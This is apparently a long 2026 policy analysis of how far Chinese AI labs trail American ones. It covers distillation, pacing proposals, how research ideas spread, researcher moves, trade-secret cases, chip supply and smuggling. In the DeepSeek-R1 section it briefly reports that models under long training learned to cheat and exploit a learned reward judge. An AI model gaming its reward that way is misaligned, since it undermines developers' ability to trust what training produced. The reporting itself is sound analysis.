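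It might not have needed much help, though. OpenAI's release showed everyone that reasoning models worked, and a lab that knows this can build its own. In that case followers need the leader only for occasional big discoveries and can do the rest themselves, so a short American pause would hardly slow them. Both countries have also gained from better chips and more spending, which would make them advance together even if neither learned from the other.

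Researchers disagree about whether China's AI gains come more from distilling American models or from its own work. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that distillation lets Chinese developers improve faster than they could alone and frees their scarce compute for other uses. It adds that the benefits spread, because once one lab has learned from an American model, others can freely distil that lab's model. CEPA, another think tank, points out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, studied in China and reportedly chose to recruit a home-grown team. It expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years whatever the United States does. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts do not think training on American models fully explains China's gains.

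*America First* says that K3 borrows from American models, but also that Chinese labs invented several techniques American labs now use. It calls its own argument speculation that is not "particularly empirically grounded".

The evidence suggests that distillation has shortened the Chinese lag by only one to three months. If so, it is hard to believe the pure form of the tied view, in which a follower owes nearly all its progress to the leader. The leader's ideas and the use of American models for everyday research could shorten the lag further, but such a follower would have gained more from distillation, its most direct way of copying the leader.

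### What slowing down would cost

One can put an upper limit on the cost of pacing by assuming that Chinese progress is entirely home-grown. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its next ones. Anthropic will try 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delays that such measures would cause:

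| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues uses up only two or three days of the lead. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The 14-day version would use up little of a six-month lead even in the worst case, while the long version could use up most of it by the time AI can do nearly all office work.

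Abu Baker argues on similar grounds that a one-month American slowdown would not risk the lead. StanislavKrym replies that this depends on keeping the weights safe. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, the leading Chinese developer is also about six months behind in mid-2026, and it gets to within two months only after stealing an American model.

Parrack argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil or steal it, and that pacing would allow time to improve security. If it did, the months of lead protected from theft would make up for some of the months lost to pacing. Parrack also thinks pacing may lose America almost no time, because OpenAI has already lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. But Parrack's main reason for thinking America has room to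 slow down is its much larger supply of compute.

Lifland thinks none of this provides enough time, because making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland considers an international agreement probably necessary. This argument is weaker if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, since Chinese developers would then stall soon after catching up.

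### How to tell the two apart

A short pause would not show which kind of follower the leader has, because both kinds would keep catching up for the first six months. The difference would appear when the follower reached the best model it could learn from. A follower that depends on the leader's models would stall there, while one that makes its own advances would go past it. No Chinese model has ever led the ECI, so Chinese developers have not yet reached that point.

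*America First* suggests measuring the share of each foreign model's ability that comes from the public capabilities of American models. Only the developer could do this well. It could train the same model twice, with and without American outputs in the data, and compare the scores, but a Chinese lab would have little reason to publish the result.

The recent American speed-up makes it possible to test the tied view without anyone pausing. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. If Chinese developers follow six months behind, one of them should reach 174 around May 2027. If they instead continue at 13 points a year from K3.1 Pro's 162, they should reach it around the end of September. A late arrival would prove little, because American chip rules also tightened in November and could explain the delay. An arrival in May would be strong evidence for the tied view, unless the Chinese labs'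 own models had by then begun to speed up their research.

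## How fast do research ideas reach rivals, through papers and through people?

Rivals can learn the ideas behind a leader's best model even if the leader secures the weights and keeps the model private. In the cases with known dates, rivals reproduced much of a breakthrough within two weeks to seven and a half months of its announcement, without the original weights and usually without a paper explaining the method. The measured Chinese lag is about as long. Weight security does not slow the spread of ideas, and slowing it by other means would also slow the leader somewhat.

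### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. On 30 November 2020, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that AlphaFold 2 had won CASP14, a contest in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. DeepMind published the full method on 15 July 2021, the same day that an academic team led by David Baker at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which did much the same job.

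The academics had worked from an outline of AlphaFold 2. According to Epoch AI, they knew that it was a single trained system that turned a table of related proteins' sequences into a finished shape. They also knew that it used attention, which lets a network compare every part of its input with every other part, and that its last stage treated a rotated molecule as the same molecule. They had to work out the exact design, the error measure to train against and the training tricks themselves.

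RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2, though not quite as close as people often say. On a common measure of accuracy, where 100 percent is a perfect shape, AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2 percent and RoseTTAFold 80.3 percent, so RoseTTAFold's shortfall was twice as large. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used only about half the computing power, so a bigger training run might have closed some of the gap. Working from an outline, its developers recovered most of the result in seven and a half months, and DeepMind's paper then disclosed the rest.

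### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through a problem at length before answering, and reported that this raised the share of AIME competition problems solved from 12 to 74 percent. Two charts showed accuracy rising smoothly with more training and with more time spent thinking, and the page included several examples of the reasoning. OpenAI did not describe the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts. It also hid the raw reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

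The idea was worth a great deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 127 for GPT-4o. Before April 2024 the frontier rose by about 8 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so reinforcement learning added roughly what two years of earlier progress would have. (The two versions of the index differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

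DeepSeek had a comparable model on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the announcement. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the recipe in unusual detail. They took a finished raw model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. The program gave an attempt points for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, and ignored the content of the reasoning. Training then strengthened whatever had led to the better attempts, using a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO grades each attempt against the others in its group:

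$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets $+1.7$ and each wrong one $-0.6$. An older method called PPO judges attempts using a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that predicts how well each attempt will do. GRPO doesn't need one, which saves memory and computing power.

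DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without human-written solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent, above o1's 74.4 percent, but o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions, with 77.3 percent to R1's 71.5 percent.

OpenAI had disclosed the general approach, but DeepSeek still had to find a reward that worked. For reasoning tasks, a simple check of the final answer was enough. DeepSeek avoided training another network to judge the reasoning, because a model under heavy training learns to exploit such a judge. The other ingredients were already available. DeepSeek itself had published the training algorithm GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Guo and colleagues conclude that the important ingredients are hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, none of which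 was an OpenAI secret.

DeepSeek may also have had accidental help. Its base model was trained on web pages, and Guo and colleagues say a significant number of these contained answers written by OpenAI's models. American agencies go further and say DeepSeek relied on distillation for R1.

Others were quicker than DeepSeek. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University began publishing its attempt to reproduce o1 in October 2024. By November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reported that simple distillation had produced a model that beat o1-preview, the early version OpenAI had released. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had its own version working within about two weeks.

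| Breakthrough | Announced | Who followed | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 30 November 2020 | Baker's team, partly | 7.5 |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Anthropic, internally (hearsay) | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, by distillation | About 2 |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek | 4.3 |

These times all start at the announcement, and OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time earlier, as Epoch AI points out. They also come from famous successes. Nobody keeps a list of the ideas that rivals failed to reproduce or never heard about, so the typical idea may well spread more slowly.

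### Why an announcement speeds up the search

Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after Roger Bannister did in 1954. The mechanism is more definite in research. A lab looking for a new method doesn't know whether one exists, so every failure is also evidence that it is wasting its time.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some training trick would give a large gain, and can think of ten ways to do it, of which exactly one would work if the trick is real. Each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. After five failures the lab's belief that the trick exists has fallen to

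$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} \approx 11\%$$

and the next attempt has about a 2 percent chance. Most managers would stop there. If a competitor has announced that the trick works, the same five failures leave only five candidates, one of which must be right, and the next attempt has a 20 percent chance. The second lab will keep going and will probably put more people on the problem.

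An announcement can also narrow the list of approaches rivals need to try. OpenAI's charts suggested that more reinforcement learning would keep improving performance, which gave rivals a good reason to spend heavily on it before they had good results of their own.

Epoch AI notes that even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need, say, a three-month training run to use it, while the rival kept advancing. This delay applies mainly to pretraining ideas, which require training a new model. Labs could add reasoning to models they already had, which is probably why it spread so fast.

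### How much of a lead consists of ideas

If ideas contributed little to progress, their spread wouldn't matter much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated their contribution by separating the effect of computing power from everything else:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

$C$ is a model's capability on a common scale, $F$ is the computing power used to train it, and $k$ is how much capability rises with computing power when the recipe stays the same. The rest, $b$, is the quality of the recipe. They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation shared a recipe and differed in size, and got 0.168. Among frontier models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

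$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so better recipes accounted for a little over half of its progress. This estimate is very uncertain, because the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no improvement) to 50 depending on which Llama generation supplies $k$. Llama models are also open-weight models from one company, whose recipes may respond to computing power differently from those of the leading labs.

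Newer evidence suggests that ideas account for a larger share of capability growth. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's pretraining losses since the first Claude. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it has dominated the growth in capability (机器之心 reports the argument in detail). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, used fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations in training. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single run.

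The claim covers only most of the models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that the Mythos and Fable models could still have used more, and those are the ones a rival would most want. Kaplan also says that computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Labs still need enormous amounts of it, but they use much of it to find the recipe.

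A lead therefore consists of the model weights and the knowledge used to produce them, and by these estimates that knowledge accounts for half or more of recent progress.

Kaplan's disclosure may speed up the followers. A Chinese lab that doubted it could afford a frontier model now knows that $10^{26}$ calculations are enough for some of them. backslashN worries about this because many proposals for controlling AI depend on watching the largest computing clusters.

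### Whether ideas can replace chips

Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas helps trailing labs as much as this suggests. It argues that borrowed ideas cannot make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, like the one between Anthropic and the smaller Chinese labs. Ho and colleagues' estimate allows a rough test. If recipes improve sixfold a year, $m$ months of ideas reduce the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of $6^{m/12}$. A follower that suddenly caught up on six months of recipes would need about 2.4 times less computing power. Making up for a tenfold gap would take about fifteen months of ideas. Even at the top of Ho and colleagues' range, a fiftyfold improvement every year, six months of ideas would make up for only a sevenfold gap.

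Some ideas also help smaller labs less. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, the design that Kimi K3 uses, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of $10^{20}$ calculations and by a factor of 4 in one of $10^{25}$. If the saving grows by the same ratio with each tenfold increase in run size, a follower with a run of $10^{24}$ calculations would save a factor of about 3.1. That loss is modest, and it is smaller still if the leaders' training runs are smaller than outsiders had thought.

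Leaders and followers read each other's papers, but followers gain more from the exchange. Epoch AI's other objection is that the gap stays the same if both sides gain equally. That is true, but Epoch AI also says that many of the most notable innovations, such as the Transformer (the design behind all these models) and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Followers therefore get larger ideas from the leaders than they give back.

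Epoch AI mainly asks whether a poorer lab can compete at the frontier, and borrowed ideas are probably not enough for that. But they may still shorten the leader's lead. A follower with too little computing power to overtake the leader may be five months behind instead of ten because it did not have to discover reasoning models itself.

### What the Chinese labs give away

Chinese labs publish a lot. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in 2024. A model normally keeps a set of numbers in memory for every token it has already read, and MLA compresses those numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek also introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Z.ai had adopted a later DeepSeek method, sparse attention. Chan attributes this inventiveness largely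 to a shortage of chips, which forces labs to look for savings.

Other labs can also start from DeepSeek's published weights. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports conversations with people at Chinese labs in early 2026. One of them described months of experiments that did worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The same people said that two competitors' models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, were built on DeepSeek's designs. AI Proem treats these claims as unverified and cautions that they leave out a lot of work. For example, Moonshot trained K2.5 further on about 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for all of V3.

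AI Proem's informants also described a market in training data. In their example, an American lab pays about $10 million for a set of expertly labelled examples, and the supplier agrees not to resell it for one or two months. Chinese labs then buy part of it for $1 million or $2 million. Well-chosen examples reveal a lot about what to train on, so if the story is true, part of the Chinese lag is the wait for such contracts to expire. AI Proem acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal.

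American companies also borrow from Chinese ones, mostly by using their models in products. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Chan, and a growing number of Silicon Valley startups build on Chinese open models. In July, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were doing the same. This saves those companies money but hardly lengthens the American lead, because the leading labs have stronger models.

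### Whether the leaders publish less

Chan says that American AI companies in general have pulled back from sharing cutting-edge results as research costs have grown. Google published the Transformer in 2017 with enough detail for others to build one. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

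A rival that waited for an embargoed paper would start six months late and then have to train a model, which would leave it further behind than the best Chinese labs are. Those labs must therefore be getting the leaders' ideas sooner by another route, or finding equivalents themselves, as DeepSeek did with o1.

The labs have become more open about their pretraining losses. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses back to GPT-3.5, hoping that labs could use such numbers to agree on when to slow down. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded with Anthropic's numbers twelve days later. The figures show how good the models are and when they improved, but not how the labs improved them.

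Leading labs also have models they have not yet released. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's own index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Nobody outside Anthropic can distil the internal model or study its behaviour. Rivals can learn the ideas behind it only through people, unless they break in or make a lucky guess.

### What people carry in their heads

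A paper describes the method that worked, but it seldom lists the variants that failed or the warning signs that led an experienced researcher to stop a training run early. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins reported that none of the British laboratories he studied had managed to build a new type of laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit, because people can use it without being able to write it all down.

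*DeepSeek-R1* is valuable partly because it contains some of this kind of knowledge. Guo and colleagues report that one setting, the clip ratio, makes training unstable if it is too high and too weak if it is too low. The model also learned to cheat if it was rewarded for too long by a network trained on human preferences, so they used that reward only for the last 400 steps. A competitor could discover these things without the paper, but only by wasting some runs. The Shanghai team that tried to reproduce o1 published its failed attempts for the same reason, and its paper, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), argues that such accounts often teach more than success stories.

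Hiring from a leading lab helps most when the follower is short of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research as thinking of ideas and then using compute to find out which of them work. A new employee who already knows which ideas work spares the lab that testing. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so one experienced person from a leading lab could save a follower many thousands of chip-hours.

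*DeepSeek-R1* names its contributors and sometimes gives their tasks. It credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO, for example, and marks several others as having left the company. One of these, Fuli Luo, went on to lead Xiaomi's model team. AI Proem heard in early 2026 that DeepSeek's next release was delayed partly because rivals had poached important staff. Know-how seems to circulate in China much as it does in San Francisco.

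### Where the researchers work

The leading American labs depend on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a top AI conference, and found that in 2022 about 38 percent of the leading researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with about 37 percent in the United States.

Most leading Chinese researchers at American institutions stay there. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 of them from 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay is one reason. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

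DeepSeek shows that a Chinese lab can do mostly without staff who have returned from abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers, in a study for the Hoover Institution. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only a year. This may be bad news for American policy, since China now trains its own experts. It also suggests that DeepSeek did not learn to build R1 from returning staff, which is consistent with the lab already having GRPO and needing only to know that the approach worked.

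A few senior people have moved to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, who had been at Google for about 17 years, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic research on AI models. Tencent made Shunyu Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist in December 2025. People at this level know which projects a leading lab has started and which it has abandoned, so one such move could matter more than dozens of moves by junior researchers.

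Those moves have had no clear effect on the lag so far. Moonshot and Alibaba, not ByteDance or Tencent, made the four models that were China's best on release between January and July 2026. Yao had been in the job for well under a year by then, so this is thin evidence. But a former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. If recipes improve sixfold a year, someone who left a year ago knows recipes that need about six times as much computing power as the current ones.

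### When staff take files with them

Employees may take their skills to a new job but not their employer's secrets, and courts have to draw the line between the two. The clearest AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, describing the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Ding pasted the material into a notes program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account while planning an AI company in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

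A cap on outgoing data would hardly have stopped Ding, since 2,000 pages of plain text could be sent out in fifteen hours under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. He copied information for nearly a year and was convicted almost three years after he stopped. A conviction may deter others, but it cannot recover the information.

In the other well-known case, the secrets stayed in California. Elon Musk's company xAI sued one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, accusing Li of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because it did not show that OpenAI itself had obtained or used the secrets, though xAI was allowed to amend it. A company therefore has a fair chance of stopping an individual, but a much poorer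 chance of stopping the competitor that hires them. California also refuses to enforce agreements that forbid people to work for a competitor, so the leading labs cannot use them to hold on to know-how.

### What secrecy and vetting would cost

A lab can reduce leaks by telling fewer people about each project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues on the project. The secrecy seems to have worked until OpenAI announced o1, but DeepSeek caught up within about four months of the announcement. This kind of secrecy protects a lab's lead much less after release than before it.

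The lab could also refuse to hire people it considers a risk. It would most likely turn away researchers from China, who make up a large part of the field. Even statements that sound hostile to China can drive researchers away. Another researcher named Shunyu Yao left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40 percent of the decision to Anthropic's public statements about China.

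The effect on research speed can be estimated roughly. Tadepalli uses a model, due to Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software depends on research labour $L$ and computing power $K$:

$$\text{speed} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

If vetting and secrecy together cut a lab's effective research labour by a fifth, its algorithmic progress slows to $0.8^{0.55}$, or about 88 percent, of its previous rate, and it loses 1.4 months of progress a year. If they cut its labour by half, it loses nearly four months a year.

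Secrecy lengthens the lead only once, but the slower research that comes with strict vetting shortens it every year. If the measures delay the leader's ideas by three months in reaching its followers, they add at most three months to the lead, and losing 1.4 months a year to slower research would cancel that gain in a little over two years. Strict vetting might still make sense for a leader that expects the decisive period to be short, or whose followers depend so heavily on its ideas that they slow down with it. It looks much worse against followers like DeepSeek, which developed GRPO without needing anybody's secrets.

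In the formula, labour includes AI systems, and as they do more of the research, losing human staff will set a lab back less. If the labs also train their models on internal documents and past experiments, the weights will contain more of the know-how, and weight security will begin to protect ideas as well.

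## How close could a rival stay by its own work?

Without stolen weights, and with little chance to distil American models, Chinese developers would probably be six to eleven months behind the frontier. They are about five to eight months behind now. Research ideas would still reach them within months, but they need AI chips to test those ideas and train models with them, and China has far fewer chips than the United States.

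### Who has the chips

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of seven to one. The writer Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack uses nine to one.

The gap between two companies can be wider or narrower than that. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but those are start-ups, and China's large technology companies are much richer. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025.

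| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Output in 2026 of Nvidia and of Huawei, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 |
| One flagship AI data centre, in H100-equivalents | About 1.2 million | 81,000 | 14 |
| Data centres of all kinds | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The second row comes from an Epoch AI study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, but the Ascends are much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100. The total computing power of Huawei's chips therefore comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent on Epoch AI's most generous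 assumptions.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories make little of it. They also cannot print transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and American export controls keep them from buying the machines they would need to do so. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

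Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028.

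China has less trouble getting buildings and power than chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted over 24 gigawatts of data centres there, more than in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. If China could get chips as easily as buildings, the American advantage would be closer to two to one than to seven to one.

### From chips to research speed

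Labs use most of their compute to test ideas, so a lab with more chips can run more experiments at once. It can also run more copies of its own AI models to write code, set up experiments and read the results.

But ten times as many chips do not make research ten times as fast. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a lab that already tests its fifty best ideas gains less from testing the next fifty. Parrack allows for this in estimating how much the American advantage is worth. Nine to one nationally becomes about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart, presumably because the United States divides its chips among more leading labs. Parrack then puts the American lab's research at something like 1.9 times the speed, which is what one gets if speed grows with the square root of compute:

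$$3.5^{0.5} \approx 1.9$$

The exact exponent matters little here. The formula Tadepalli uses for research speed has an exponent of 0.45 for compute, which makes research at the lab with 3.5 times the chips 1.8 times as fast. How much of the work AI does matters more. In that formula, chips supply only the experiments, while people supply most of the labour. If AI systems did all the labour, the lab with 3.5 times the chips would also have 3.5 times the researchers, and its research would be 3.5 times as fast.

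Parrack's figure of 1.9 also assumes that both labs have equally capable models. The leader's models are better, so its AI researchers should be better too, which makes 1.9 an underestimate. The square-root rule gives a higher figure, 3.2, against a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute.

A more serious weakness, which Parrack lists as an objection, is that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If the leading Chinese lab holds less than 29 percent of China's AI compute, which is one part in 3.5, a national project with all of it would have more compute than the leading American lab. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's largest cloud company leases about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. If the leading lab's share of AI chips is similar, pooling would give it five times its current compute, or 1.4 times as much as the American lab has. To do this,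 the Chinese government would have to shut down most of the country's commercial AI and get rival companies to run one project on a mixture of chips in different cities. It has shown no sign of trying, but it might if it came to think the race was nearly decided.

### From research speed to months

If nothing passed from the leader to the follower, American labs working at 1.9 times the speed would make in 6.4 months the progress that takes a Chinese lab a year, and the lag would grow by more than five months every year. The lag has not grown at that rate. K3.1 Pro's lag of six months this October was slightly below the average for 2023 to 2025.

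Now suppose that every new recipe reached the follower at once, so that only the amount of compute differed. The lag would then stay fixed at the time the leaders need to multiply their effective compute by the ratio $R$ between the two labs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is

$$L = 12 \times \log_{10} R \text{ months,}$$

or 6.5 months for a ratio of 3.5 and twelve months for a ratio of ten.

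Recipes take time to spread. DeepSeek needed about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Since better recipes account for roughly half of the frontier's progress, a four-month delay adds about two months to the lag, bringing it to eight and a half. Distillation probably shortens the lag by one to three months, to between five and a half and seven and a half, which is close to what evaluators measure.

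The match is only modestly reliable because the inputs are rough. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, for example, the 6.5 months would shrink to 5.5.

DeepSeek's R1 fits this arithmetic badly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. A tenfold gap implies a lag of about a year, but R1 came out four months after o1. Reasoning was then a new technique, and a new technique usually offers large gains for little computation. Still, the case shows that a good team can match a particular model many months sooner than the arithmetic predicts.

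### How Chinese labs make up the difference

Chan credits the chip shortage for much of the Chinese labs' inventiveness, and DeepSeek's published methods are the best-known example. Epoch AI agrees that a lab short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while a lab with huge training runs loses more when a risky idea fails and may stick to proven methods. But a lab also needs compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and Epoch AI thinks labs with more compute probably innovate at least as fast.

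China also has many strong labs. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes the competition between them as brutal, yet they build on one another's published models, so open releases partly pool the country's compute. Baidu gave up its closed-model policy after R1, citing DeepSeek's example.

In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable, and Epoch AI had already seen Alibaba move towards closed releases in the spring. If more models are closed, each Chinese lab would have to repeat more of its competitors' work, and China would probably fall further behind.

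Smuggling has brought a great many chips into China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put even the highest estimates in the tens of thousands. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman say in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there, nearly nine times the power of Horinger's AI servers. Even if the smuggled chips did no more computing per watt than Huawei's, they would add up to over 700,000 H100-equivalents, most of a year's output for Huawei.

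The public evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much from Taiwan in servers, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, fall into the same customs category, so the records alone cannot give an exact count of AI servers.

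Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says its rule of 19 November is meant to keep companies from using this remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,824 units each, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia,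 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

State support is the remaining advantage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that state policy and capital back the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Public money can pay for data centres, electricity and salaries, and some of it goes into building a domestic chip industry. But for the next few years it cannot buy enough advanced chips, because China lacks the factories to make them.

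### How much of this is China's own

A follower can depend on the leader's technology even without its weights. Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. RAND reports that TSMC made about 3 million processor dies for these chips through a Chinese front company, in breach of American export rules. The dies gave China the computing power of about a million H100s.

Huawei also depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei produces in 2026 will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and it expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that share to only about 11 percent in 2028.

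Chinese labs can train large models on domestic chips, but less easily than on Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for these chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for years. RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If Meituan's chips were as powerful as Huawei's average chip this year, the cluster would equal about 29,000 H100s, which is enough to train a serious model but about 2 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

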